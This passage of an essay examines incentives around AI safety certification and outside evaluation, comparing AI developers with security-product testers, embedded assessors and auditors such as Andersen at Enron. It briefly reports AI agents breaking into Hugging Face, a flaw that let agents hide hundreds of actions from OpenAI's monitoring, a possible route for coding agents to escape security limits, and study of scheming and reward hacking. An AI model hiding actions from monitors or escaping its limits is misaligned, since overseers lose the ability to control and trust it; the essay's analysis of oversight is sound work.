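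AI buyers would find it hard to be properly sceptical even if they tried. In Milgrom's model, the buyer can tell that the salesman is withholding something, but a customer who reads a developer's safety report doesn't know which tests the developer ran and left out. If the developer publishes no result on some danger, it may have withheld a bad result or never tested for that danger.

Requiring developers to publish every result would not entirely solve this. Dranove and Jin describe theoretical work showing that such rules can lead sellers to collect less information. A drug company that has to publish every study of side effects might run fewer studies, and a developer might avoid looking for a dangerous ability that it would then have to announce.

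Competition can also discourage sellers of good products from disclosing their quality. If certificates showed that two developers' models were equally safe, customers would choose between them on price, and both developers might earn less. Both can therefore prefer not to disclose, even when disclosure is free. A whole industry may also prefer not to disclose. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarette makers, who were all reluctant to disclose long-term harms even if some brands were less harmful than others. Similarly, a developer whose model was somewhat harder to misuse than its rivals' might not want to publicise how easily people could misuse any of them.

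Buyers' scepticism would still help if they could manage it. The developer whose buyers don't require a certificate for its tool has a threshold of 0.80. If those buyers treated refusing verification as a bad sign, and the developer lost 6 as a result, its threshold would fall to about 0.67.

### What a certifier chooses to reveal

The certifier has its own interests. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) analyses a monopoly certifier that chooses how much of what it learns to disclose. In the cases Lizzeri studies, the certifier does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimum, and it can still keep a large share of the gains from trade.

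For example, the certifier could set a standard that all five developers meet. If buyers assume that any developer without a certificate is the worst, a certified model sells for the average, 3, and an uncertified one for 1, so each developer will pay up to 2 for the certificate. The certifier collects 10, and buyers learn nothing that would help them choose. If the certifier instead published each model's exact value and charged everyone the same fee, the weaker developers would have no reason to pay. It could then collect at most 4.5, by charging the best three developers 1.5 each. The certifier can profit without informing buyers because they are sceptical of uncertified sellers, the same scepticism that forces sellers to be open in Milgrom's model.

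This result depends partly on quality being fixed. *Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013) points out that when sellers choose how much to invest in quality, a certifier has to reveal something to give them an incentive to invest. AI developers make this choice, so a monopoly certifier of AI might reveal more than the one in Lizzeri's model. Lizzeri also finds that competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure.

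Competition may not be enough to keep the market well informed if sellers choose the test. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, conclude that simple pass-or-fail certificates are then likely to dominate the market. They add that a planner who cared about everyone's welfare could make the market better informed by raising the standard for a pass.

Security software testers compete with one another, but some publish results much as DeMarzo and colleagues would predict. In May 2026 the Austrian laboratory AV-Comparatives (2026) certified nine products for detecting attacks on company networks. It lists only the products that passed and gives the other vendors private feedback. Buyers can read a detailed report on each certified product, but if Microsoft's isn't on the list, they can't tell whether it failed or wasn't tested. In another of the laboratory's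 tests, 11 of 14 products reached the top grade, and AV-Comparatives' *Toughest Test Yet* (2026) does not name the other three. The laboratory has raised the pass mark for that test from 90% to 92% since introducing it.

Keeping failures secret makes vendors more willing to take part. If nobody learns of a failure, the loss from failing drops to zero, and the developer with a gain of 10 volunteers whenever its chance of passing exceeds 0.10. A pass is still informative if the test is hard. But buyers can infer very little from a vendor's absence from the list of passes, so vendors face less of the pressure that drives unravelling.

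### NSS Labs and the companies it tested

Security vendors are a useful comparison because their customers also struggle to judge what they are buying. NSS Labs, a testing firm, graded products as Recommended, Neutral or Caution, and published poor grades. Vendors paid for private tests but not for group tests, according to NSS Labs (2019).

In 2016 CrowdStrike, which sells software that protects company computers, hired NSS Labs to test its Falcon product privately. It dropped the arrangement because of concerns about the quality of the testing, including a test in which legitimate programs such as Skype showed up as malicious. NSS Labs then obtained Falcon through a reseller and tested it. CrowdStrike sued in February 2017 to stop publication, but the court refused, and NSS Labs published the report, giving Falcon a poor grade.

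In September 2018, NSS Labs sued the security vendors CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET, along with the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body to which all three vendors belonged. The complaint, as quoted in SecurityWeek's *Simmering Tensions in the Antivirus World Erupt Again*, alleged that the vendors had agreed on licence terms that purported to forbid comparative testing, even by their own customers. NSS Labs also objected to a draft AMTSO standard that would have given vendors advance notice of how a laboratory would test their products. SearchSecurity reported that NSS Labs compared this to handing out the answers before an exam.

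The defendants denied wrongdoing. According to CyberScoop's *NSS Labs files antitrust suit against multiple cybersecurity vendors*, CrowdStrike said it supported independent testing and named three other organisations that had tested its products. The court dismissed the complaint in August 2019 for failing to state a legal claim, according to Wilson Sonsini (2019), the law firm that represented Symantec. NSS Labs filed an amended version but withdrew it in December, before any court had decided whether the vendors had conspired. It said that AMTSO had become fairer and more balanced.

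CrowdStrike's objections to the 2017 test had some substance. In May 2019 NSS Labs retracted the result and apologised, admitting that its testing was incomplete and that it had not properly configured Falcon with its protective features switched on (Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019)). The retraction was part of a confidential settlement, so outsiders can't tell what else influenced it, but NSS Labs did admit a specific error.

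A vendor that resists a test may therefore have a bad product, or a good one that it fears the tester will wrongly fail. The threshold example covers both motives, since p is the chance of passing, which depends on the test's accuracy as well as the model's safety. Careless testing can therefore deter careful developers too. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that its model is safe, but the evaluator wrongly fails one safe model in five. Even if the evaluator fails every unsafe model, the developer's chance of passing is only 72%. That is just high enough for a developer without a tool business to volunteer for testing, but too low for one that sells tools to customers who don't demand the certificate.

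CrowdStrike's record suggests that vendors care more about having some control over who tests them than about avoiding testing altogether. A licence that requires the vendor's permission to publish a comparison could provide that control, since the vendor can approve the tests it expects to pass. AI developers have a similar power over any evaluator that needs their approval to publish.

NSS Labs closed on October 15, 2020, blaming the pandemic. Former employees told SearchSecurity (*NSS Labs ceases operations amid financial turmoil*, 2020) that it had been short of money long before, and some thought the antitrust suit had been expensive and unwinnable. One former employee told Dark Reading (*NSS Labs Abrupt Shutdown Leaves Many Unanswered Questions*, 2020) that vendors, who provided most of its revenue, were losing faith in its work. Others pointed to trouble at the private equity firm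 that had bought it a year earlier.

NSS Labs had also tried to sell its own security product, which monitored attacks and checked whether a company's defences were working. Its former chief executive, Vikram Phatak, said that raising venture capital for it was a mistake and that "having two businesses under one roof just didn't work". He was complaining about the difficulty of running a software company and a service company together, not about bias in the tests. But he also thought that a successor should be built around the needs of the companies that buy security products. The people who benefit most from public tests were not paying enough for them, and Phatak thought that a business built around buyers would probably not grow fast enough for venture capitalists.

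### The withdrawals from MITRE's test

After NSS Labs closed, many vendors put their hopes in MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government. Each year MITRE imitates the methods of real hacking groups and records which steps of the attack each product detects. Taking part is voluntary, and MITRE publishes all the results.

About 30 vendors took part in 2023, 19 in 2024 and only 11 in 2025, according to Poireault (2026), in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks were among those that stayed out in 2025, and they gave very similar reasons:

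- Microsoft wanted to focus its resources on product innovation and on the Secure Future Initiative, its programme for improving its own security (Selvaraj (2025), in *Microsoft’s participation in MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluations*).
- SentinelOne wanted its engineers to work on projects for customers and on its product plans (SentinelOne (2025)).
- Palo Alto Networks said it was adjusting the focus of its engineering and testing resources.

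MITRE's chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, accepted that the test took a lot of work. He also told Infosecurity Magazine (*Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test*, 2025) that MITRE tries to make it harder each year and sometimes doesn't "get the balance quite right". In 2024 MITRE started recording how many alerts each product raised, which counts against software that detects attacks by flagging nearly everything. In 2025 it added attacks on cloud systems. MITRE had also let lapse a forum where it discussed each year's goals with vendors.

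Palo Alto's record suggests another reason. It reported detecting every technique in the previous two rounds. A third perfect result would have added little to its advertising, but a worse one would have been news, and the test was getting harder. In terms of the threshold example, it had less to gain from passing and was less likely to pass. This is an inference from the company's position, and the same facts fit its own explanation that its engineers had better things to do.

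Some people in the industry thought the test had lost much of its value anyway. Igal Gofman, an engineering director at CrowdStrike, called it "vendor theater" in which companies spent heavily for publicity. Gofman was criticising a test that his own employer, a competitor of the companies that left, still used in 2025.

The design of the test lends some support to this criticism. IT-Administrator's *EDR und XDR* calls it an open-book exam. MITRE names the hacking group months ahead, and vendors can tune their products for that group and adjust them during the test, although MITRE marks any detection that follows an adjustment. MITRE publishes counts for each step of the attack, without scores or rankings, and vendors do most of the converting of those counts into percentages, which they use in advertisements. In 2021 a single step could produce several detections, so a vendor could in theory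 have calculated a detection rate above 100%. A Forrester analyst warned in SecurityWeek that a vendor claiming 100% was probably showing selected results, using unrealistic settings or treating the exercise as a competition.

A seller can thus use the results of an outside test to produce its own report. Microsoft was still using its MITRE ranking to promote Defender in December 2024, six months before it withdrew from the test. If customers accept a percentage that the vendor calculated, the vendor can keep quoting last year's figure without taking this year's test.

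Customers could have assumed the worst about the three companies that left, as Milgrom's buyers would, but the companies evidently didn't expect this to hurt them much. All three are well known, and Dranove and Jin suggest that favourable reviews help most when a company lacks a strong brand. Field Effect (2026), a small Canadian firm, fits this pattern. It issued a press release just to say that it would take part in MITRE's 2026 test, and repeated there that it had detected every attack step in 2024. There are exceptions to the pattern, since large vendors such as CrowdStrike and Trend Micro took part in 2025.

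Not all the vendors that withdrew gave up outside testing. By September 2026 Palo Alto had joined PIVOT, a new programme at the British laboratory SE Labs, along with CrowdStrike, Sophos, Fortinet and Broadcom. SE Labs plans to publish results in January 2027, after analysts from the research firms Forrester and Gartner have examined its evidence. Palo Alto's products also appeared on both of AV-Comparatives' lists in 2026. Poireault did not name Microsoft or SentinelOne among the vendors that had joined PIVOT.

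Large security vendors keep submitting to outside tests, probably because enough of their customers want to see results. But they can switch testers, so a tester that makes its test harder risks losing them. The tests also cover only the tools they sell. No one could have learned from MITRE's results on Defender about the neglected key that let hackers into Microsoft's own email service in 2023.

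### What AI buyers ask for

Brundage and colleagues predict that a developer that passes a rigorous audit will have an advantage in winning contracts, particularly from governments and regulated industries. Customers could rely on one shared assessment instead of each investigating the model themselves. If something went wrong, a customer could also point to the audit as evidence that it had taken reasonable care.

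In this case, tool buyers require the certificate, and the threshold falls to 0.60. This is plausible, but in January 2026 it was mostly a forecast. Brundage and colleagues said that auditing as they defined it did not yet exist, so no developer could have used it to win contracts. They also urged governments to require audits in their purchasing rules, most strictly for uses such as health and defence, which suggests that few such rules existed. Several of the contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and would benefit if buyers demanded more evaluation.

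In its dispute with Anthropic over military uses of AI, the US government wanted fewer restrictions. A customer like this gives developers more commercial reason to offer flexibility, but not to obtain a safety certificate.

Corporate buyers often ask software suppliers for certificates, but the common ones do not measure how well a safety tool works or how safely a model behaves. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm assesses a company's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality. For ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI published in 2023, a certifier checks whether an organisation has suitable procedures for identifying and handling risks. Both are useful to a bank that is about to give a supplier its clients' records, but neither requires anyone to check whether a filter misses attacks, or whether a model will help with a weapon or hide its aims from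 its developer.

Such certificates may even lead sellers to put less effort into the aspects of quality they don't cover, much as test scores lead teachers to neglect untested skills in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example. Dranove and Jin cite theoretical work that finds this effect when sellers have to disclose only one aspect of quality.

Buyers of specialised AI security tools often can't get even this much. Zeltser warns that a young company may ship a product before it has any outside validation, and that some vendors keep their documentation behind a sales call. He advises buyers to run a trial before relying on the product. A trial can show whether a filter slows the system down, raises too many false alarms or misses attacks the buyer already knows how to stage, but it is a poor test against attacks the buyer hasn't thought of. After a successful trial, the buyer may also feel that an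 independent test is unnecessary.

Developers' published reports on their models gave buyers little outside evidence at the end of 2025. Brundage and colleagues found that the documents accompanying new models often didn't explain how outsiders had tested the models and sometimes didn't name the testers. Most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. They usually tested a model once, although developers update their models frequently. Anthropic and OpenAI have since let in outside assessors, but amid public alarm about safety, and neither company presented the move mainly as a response to customers.

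Developers can have good reasons to want an outside check even if no customer asks for one. American and British government institutes found safety problems before some releases, and the developers then fixed them, which is much cheaper than doing so after an accident. But a confidential test provides that benefit too. Vendors paid NSS Labs for private tests for much the same reason, while disputing its public ones.

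Stronger demand for public proof might come from insurers. The safety-testing company Underwriters Laboratories began in 1894 as a bureau set up by American fire insurers, who had to pay when faulty wiring burned down a building. Manufacturers paid the bureau to test their electrical devices, which gave those with good products a way to stand out. But *Coarse Grades* notes that Underwriters Laboratories typically keeps exact results confidential, so buyers see only that a product passed.

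Brundage and colleagues expect audits to give AI insurers the data they need to set prices, and cite a proposed underwriting standard that would factor in whether a model had passed an audit. Some insurers now exclude all harm caused by AI from their policies, so they have no reason to assess how likely a failure is.

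## When developers own the tests or pay the testers

Demand for outside checks achieves little unless someone outside the developers can carry them out. Few organisations know how to test a frontier model well, and a developer that sells safety tools has commercial reasons to deal with most of them. It may buy a company that makes tests, hire the people who write them, or become a customer that a small testing firm can't afford to lose. Any of these can improve the developer's products while leaving fewer people free to contradict it.

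### OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo

A bank that has built an agent on a language model can use Promptfoo to simulate jailbreaks, prompt injection and attempts to extract clients' data, and can rerun the same attacks after every change.

A developer that wants to own a popular test can easily afford one. Engineers Ian Webster and Michael D'Angelo founded Promptfoo in July 2024, and it had just over 20 employees when OpenAI moved to buy it (Infosecurity Magazine, *OpenAI's Promptfoo Deal Plugs Agentic AI Testing Gap*). It had raised about $23 million, and investors reportedly valued it at $86 million in July 2025 (Kovacs, *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo*). Anthropic had enough cash in June 2026 to buy more than a thousand such companies at that valuation.

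OpenAI announced its purchase of Promptfoo on March 9, 2026, without giving a price. By then, more than a quarter of the Fortune 500 were using Promptfoo's tools. OpenAI planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for creating and running agents, so that customers could test their agents there and keep records of the tests for regulators and their own compliance staff. It also promised to continue the open-source version.

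Customers can still use that version to compare OpenAI's models with its rivals', because they run it themselves and choose which models it attacks. Promptfoo's instructions for testing Google's Model Armor show that the tool works on other companies' products. If OpenAI dropped support for a rival's models, outside programmers could restore it in their own copy of the code.

Keeping the comparison useful is harder. Developers train their models against known attacks, so a test loses its value unless somebody keeps adding new attacks. With the purchase, the people who know most about adding them move to OpenAI. OpenAI promised to keep building the open-source project, but its announcement did not commit to treating every developer's models alike.

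A developer that owns a safety test can gain an unfair advantage without cheating. Suppose two developers' models each fail on 20 of every 100 new attacks, and one of the developers owns the test. It sees next month's 100 attacks early and trains its model to resist the 20 that work. Customers who then run the test see no failures from the owner's model and 20 from its rival's. The two models may still be equally vulnerable to attacks that nobody has written yet. The owner could avoid this by giving new attacks to all developers on the same day, and a large customer could write some attacks of its own.

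A company may run OpenAI's agents on OpenAI's Frontier platform, test them with OpenAI's tool and show the resulting report to its regulator. The report may be accurate and useful, but the customer is the only party outside OpenAI's control that has checked the product, and the tool shows the customer only what it is built to detect.

There is also a good argument for the purchase. People skilled at breaking agents will work for the company that can repair the underlying model, and they may get faster results than they did selling software to banks. But OpenAI's stated plan was about customers' agents, so core safety would improve only if the findings reach the teams that train the models.

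Besides Promptfoo, OpenAI has been interested in another maker of testing tools, the interpretability company Goodfire. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* cites a report in The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI considered paying more than $5 billion for Goodfire, which turned it down. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its four outside assessors, so if the sale had gone through, Goodfire would have been assessing its own parent company.

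### Setting the measures

A developer can influence a test it doesn't own by advising evaluators on how to run it. OpenAI has published such advice, including guidance on the harness, the software that gives a model tools and memory during a test. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.5 model did better on long simulated cyberattacks when the harness condensed earlier steps so that the model could still use the relevant ones. An evaluator whose harness didn't do this would have underestimated what the model could do.

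This advice is valuable, and outsiders might not have worked it out themselves. Following it makes the model look more dangerous, so OpenAI is very unlikely to have given it to get a better safety result. But a developer could misuse the same expertise when a test goes badly by arguing that the harness was unrealistic, and few outsiders would know enough to disagree.

In September 2026 OpenAI went further and published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. One principle gives the company time to fix findings before assessors publish them (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay protects the public when attackers could exploit a flaw, and security researchers commonly allow one. A delay is harder to justify when the finding is that the company misjudged a risk or ignored its own procedures, because attackers gain nothing from reading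 about that.

### Publishing a test or keeping it secret

Developers have given some safety tools away. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri as open-source software. Petri uses AI to hold long simulated conversations with a model and look for misbehaviour. The same month OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that anyone can download and use to sort content according to a written policy. A university or a rival company can use tools like these to repeat a developer's test and dispute the result.

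Publishing safety tests and filters can make them less effective. A developer can train its model on a published test until the model passes without being safer, and attackers can practise against a published filter until they get through. A developer that sells safety tools also has a commercial reason for secrecy, since a competitor could copy a published collection of attacks and sell it. Outsiders cannot tell the two motives apart, because a company that withholds its best tests to protect sales can truthfully say that publishing them would also help attackers.

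A developer can let others benefit from a secret test by running it on their models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models, and OpenAI published its results. Each company's models were thus tested on questions the company had not written. But both companies sell models and have an interest in the public trusting the industry, so a rival is an imperfect substitute for an independent tester.

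A developer can also show its tests to an outside body in confidence. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to do this with Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory. Transluce will review private tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score by a trick instead of doing the task). Keeping the tests confidential avoids revealing them to attackers or competitors, but the public has to rely on what Transluce is willing and allowed to report.

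### METR inside Anthropic

Since October 2026, the six METR employees at Anthropic have had roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

Anthropic requires, among other things, that its evaluators hold no stake in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. That rule would prevent Anthropic from becoming an evaluator's main customer, though it might still allow a modest fee.

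METR can publish without Anthropic's permission, apart from the narrow redactions. It can also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal what was removed (Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026)). This is a useful check, because a company that redacted an embarrassing passage would risk a public complaint from the one outside group that had read it.

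These terms clearly improve on earlier ones. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating developers had to approve any of their private information that METR disclosed. In a pilot at OpenAI that summer, METR could not independently reveal what the company had redacted.

The shortage of qualified evaluators explains one of the remaining gaps. Anthropic withholds details of its models' architecture from evaluators because they may also work for other companies, and it fears leaks. METR keeps the team at Anthropic separate, so that even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. Leaks to rivals would be less of a worry if there were enough experts for each developer to have its own evaluators.

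Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. It admits that the parallel is imperfect. A bank cannot refuse its examiners, but METR works at Anthropic by agreement.

### OpenAI's four assessors

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". The agreements OpenAI announced on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* are narrower and differ considerably from one another.

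| Assessor | What it examines | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement |
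| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; a fuller assessment planned for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some |

Transluce has been the most open about its financial terms. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce and its staff accept no payment for the pilot, but OpenAI covers computing, equipment and desks. OpenAI compensated earlier outside testers with funding or subsidised computing, according to a summary of its terms by the marketing company Stan Ventures.

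An assessor that takes no money can still depend on the developer for access. Transluce hopes to return in 2027 with broader permissions, and OpenAI decides whether it gets them. A harsh report might make OpenAI less willing to invite Transluce back.

OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI would be reckless to let strangers examine its most valuable software without screening them, but it could use the same power to turn away a researcher it disliked. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot and will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

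Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches an assessor, Apollo has to bring OpenAI in before a substantive conversation, Boise State Public Radio reported. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something. These rules make it hard for a worried employee to tip off an assessor in private, and such tips are one of the main things assessors can get from employees but not from documents.

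Employees might hesitate anyway. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly over how they shared information in an outside collaboration. One had been the company's technical contact for evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Whether or not OpenAI had good grounds, the firings may make their colleagues more careful about what they say to outsiders.

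OpenAI's redaction terms are closer to Anthropic's. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but it can't request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo and Transluce can both explain publicly how the redactions affected their conclusions. OpenAI's protocols also include disclosure periods before publication.

The tightest restriction is on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will be able to study at least one of these models but can't publish any results about it. An unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody above the company's managers will read it. The public won't see the report, even though a model in internal use can already do harm, as happened when agents broke into Hugging Face.

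Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) concluded that an independent investigation would not let OpenAI control so much of what assessors examine. Apollo said the pilot fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. In December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI was treating the job as covering "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026)). If Apollo sees too little, it may be unable to tell whether OpenAI's models would work against their users, and an inconclusive report could easily reassure people who read only the headline.

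OpenAI may not be entirely free to abandon the programme. It tied the assessments to an agreement with the White House, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes. The agreement, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed, commits the companies to independent assessments.

### Assessors with products of their own

Two of OpenAI's assessors, Goodfire and Apollo, also have a commercial interest in safety tools. Goodfire has an interpretability platform. Apollo promotes a tool called Watcher and has a team building monitors that check coding agents for leaked secrets, actions beyond their instructions and attempts to evade oversight (Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026)). Apollo announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Transluce, which remains a nonprofit,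 also lists a product called Docent for analysing agents' behaviour.

OpenAI isn't necessarily a customer of either company. Goodfire will use its own platform to monitor OpenAI's training runs and help correct unwanted behaviour. This makes OpenAI a user of the platform, but it may not be paying for it. Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked much like contract work. Even without a fee, Goodfire's role is closer to a supplier's than an inspector's, because it will help improve the models it examines and report mainly to the people who train them.

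Apollo's known ties to OpenAI are through research. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists joint projects, including one that tested OpenAI's methods for training models not to scheme (pursue hidden aims). OpenAI has its own system for monitoring agents, so it has no obvious need for Apollo's. The more immediate conflict of interest is that Apollo may be assessing models trained with methods it helped OpenAI test.

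Selling a product could even make an assessor too harsh. Apollo is examining whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect a model working against its developer. If Apollo reported that they wouldn't, companies using OpenAI's agents might buy a monitor from someone else, and Apollo could sell them one. OpenAI is also becoming a competitor, since it plans to sell testing and oversight to similar business customers through Frontier. These interests would counter any wish to please OpenAI, but there is no reason to expect the opposing motives to cancel out exactly.

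Apollo's public complaints are some evidence that it isn't too friendly with OpenAI, since a firm that depended on OpenAI's money would probably have kept quiet. Apollo may also value its reputation with other customers more than its relationship with OpenAI, in which case its independence comes partly from having those customers.

Looking only for payments from the assessed developer would miss other conflicts of interest. Accenture evaluates models for Anthropic, but it is also one of the consultancies that can build OpenAI's cyber models into what they sell. Different parts of its business might therefore benefit from a favourable or an unfavourable report on Anthropic. The history of accountants who sold consulting to the companies they audited gives some idea of how much such interests matter.

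### Access without the power to stop a release

Some people who worry about extinction from AI think that evaluations of this kind achieve almost nothing, and so that Anthropic and OpenAI have given away very little. An evaluator can discover a dangerous ability, but the developer can release the model anyway unless a law forbids it. These critics also object that outsiders have to show that a model is dangerous, when they think the developer should have to show that it is safe. They add that respected evaluators can reassure the public and so make a law less likely.

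The best evidence for the opposite view comes from a pilot at OpenAI between July 21 and August 11, 2026. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to study the company's system for monitoring its own agents. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions, and a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to escape their security limits (The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*). OpenAI said it had since patched the flaws in its production safeguards, and nobody had to threaten a release to get that result.

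The pilot supports the critics in one respect, because METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs and published only a broad summary of a 61-page report. Some problems are also much more expensive to fix than a hole in a monitoring system. OpenAI was keen to close this hole, which endangered the company itself.

Power over releases would also come too late for some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing a finished model could not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. To prevent such an accident, an evaluator would need to see training and internal use as they happened, and someone would need the authority to interrupt them. Even the kind of oversight the critics want therefore requires access.

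Evaluators need time to use access well. METR and a researcher from another nonprofit had six days on site to investigate the break-in. According to Mother Jones, there was so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. A law requiring inspections would run into the same problem if there were too few inspectors. One defender of evaluations has argued that evaluators who gain experience through voluntary arrangements could make such a law more practical.

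An evaluator that can publish its findings has some power over a developer, and it may have more if the developer also sells safety tools. In the earlier example, a public failure cost a developer 20, or 35 if it also sold tools. Suppose an evaluator finds a serious flaw in a new model and would publish it, and delaying the release to fix the flaw would cost 25. A developer without tools would release the model anyway and lose 20, while one that sells tools would fix the flaw to avoid losing 35.

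The terms of publication can undo this. If redactions or delays leave only a 50% chance that customers learn about the flaw, the expected loss for the developer with tools falls to 17.5, and that developer also releases the model. Who approves redactions can therefore affect whether a flawed model is released.

Some flaws would go unrepaired even if evaluators had complete freedom to publish. If the repair cost 60, neither developer would make it, however much the flaw might harm people who buy nothing from either of them. An evaluator could only warn those people, and it would take a court or a regulator to stop the release.

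## Accountants and credit rating agencies that sold other services

For decades, accountants and credit rating agencies have sold other services to the companies they judge, so researchers know much more about them than about AI assessors. The comparison with AI developers is loose, though. An auditor that sells consulting to a company whose accounts it checks could lose that income if it gives a harsh opinion. A developer that sells filters, as Google does with Model Armor, has no such motive to go easy on its customers, because it doesn't check them.

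The history applies more directly to AI assessors with their own products, such as Apollo and Goodfire, if the developers they assess start paying for those products. For developers, the closest parallel is selling a tool that tests their own models. A company that uses Promptfoo to test OpenAI's agents relies on OpenAI to find faults in its own work, which accountants call a self-review threat.

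### How consulting could improve or weaken an audit

In 1981 the accounting researcher Linda DeAngelo defined audit quality as the chance that the auditor both finds a serious error and reports it. Providing non-audit services to the same company, such as consulting or tax work, could make the auditor more likely to find errors but less likely to report them.

*The impact of auditor-provided non-audit services on audit quality* (Quick, Sánchez Toledano and Sánchez Toledano, 2023) traces the concern about reporting to another of DeAngelo's 1981 papers. Suppose an audit costs 100 a year, plus 30 in the first year for the auditor to get to know the company. Changing auditors also disrupts the company, so the existing auditor can charge 110 in later years without losing the client. Competing firms will therefore bid as little as 100 for the first year, lose 30, and expect to recover it at 10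 a year over the next three years. After the first year, a company that dislikes the auditor's opinion can threaten to change auditors, which would deprive the auditor of 30 in future profit.

The company can make that threat even if the auditor sells nothing else. If the auditor also expects to earn 20 a year from consulting over the same three years, the company can threaten to take away 90.

On the other hand, an accountant who helped install a company's accounting software should have a better idea of where to look for errors. Simunic (1984), in *Auditing, Consulting, and Auditor Independence*, looked for signs of this shared knowledge in companies' fees and found that those that bought consulting from their auditor also tended to pay more for the audit. This could mean that consulting made each hour of auditing more productive, and that companies responded by buying more hours. But complicated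 companies need more of both services anyway. When later researchers accounted for companies choosing the two services together, the link disappeared.

DeAngelo's definition shows how the two effects combine. An auditor that finds 60% of serious errors and reports 90% of those reports 54% of all serious errors. Suppose consulting helps it find 70%. The audit improves slightly if the auditor then reports 80% of the errors it finds, which is 56% of all serious errors, but gets worse if it reports only 70% of them, which is 49%. Shared knowledge can contribute to the drop in reporting, because it makes the audit cheaper to carry out and the client more profitable to keep.

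Consultants' knowledge may not reach the auditors. In interviews described in *The Revival of Large Consulting Practices at the Big 4 and Audit Quality* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2020), partners and directors at accounting firms said that consultants generally had little incentive to help their auditing colleagues.

### Andersen's work for Enron

The energy company Enron was the seventh-largest public company in the United States when it went bankrupt in December 2001. In 2000 it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002).

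Andersen charged $5.7 million for advice on Enron's dealings with a few partnerships, some of them run by Enron's finance chief. It then audited accounts that included those dealings. Robert Jaedicke, who chaired the board's audit committee, thought Enron benefited from having Andersen help design its most complex transactions from the start.

Andersen did know a great deal about Enron, and its staff had many misgivings about the accounting. But according to the Senate investigators, the firm discussed these internally and did not share them with Enron's board. In DeAngelo's terms, the auditor found problems but failed to report them. In March 2001, Andersen removed a senior partner, Carl Bass, from overseeing the Enron work at Enron's request.

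A month earlier, Andersen had discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. An internal email reported by CNN Money (2002) described the $100 million in fees that Andersen could earn from Enron as a primary consideration. Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, later argued that the money could not have swayed a $10 billion organisation, since Enron provided less than 1% of its fees. That is a fair point about the firm as a whole, but it is less convincing about the partner in charge of the account, whose standing in the firm could depend heavily on one very large client.

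Enron's collapse led Congress to pass the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which restricted what auditors could sell to their audit clients. But we can't conclude from the case that consulting was to blame, because Andersen would have risked losing $25 million a year in audit fees even if it had sold Enron nothing else. Like DuPont's plant at La Porte, Enron is also remembered because something went wrong, so it may not be typical.

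### What studies of audit fees found

In early 2001 American companies began to publish what they paid their auditors for audits and for other work, which let researchers compare many companies. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002), in *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management*, used statements that companies filed between February and June 2001 and looked for two signs that managers were manipulating profits.

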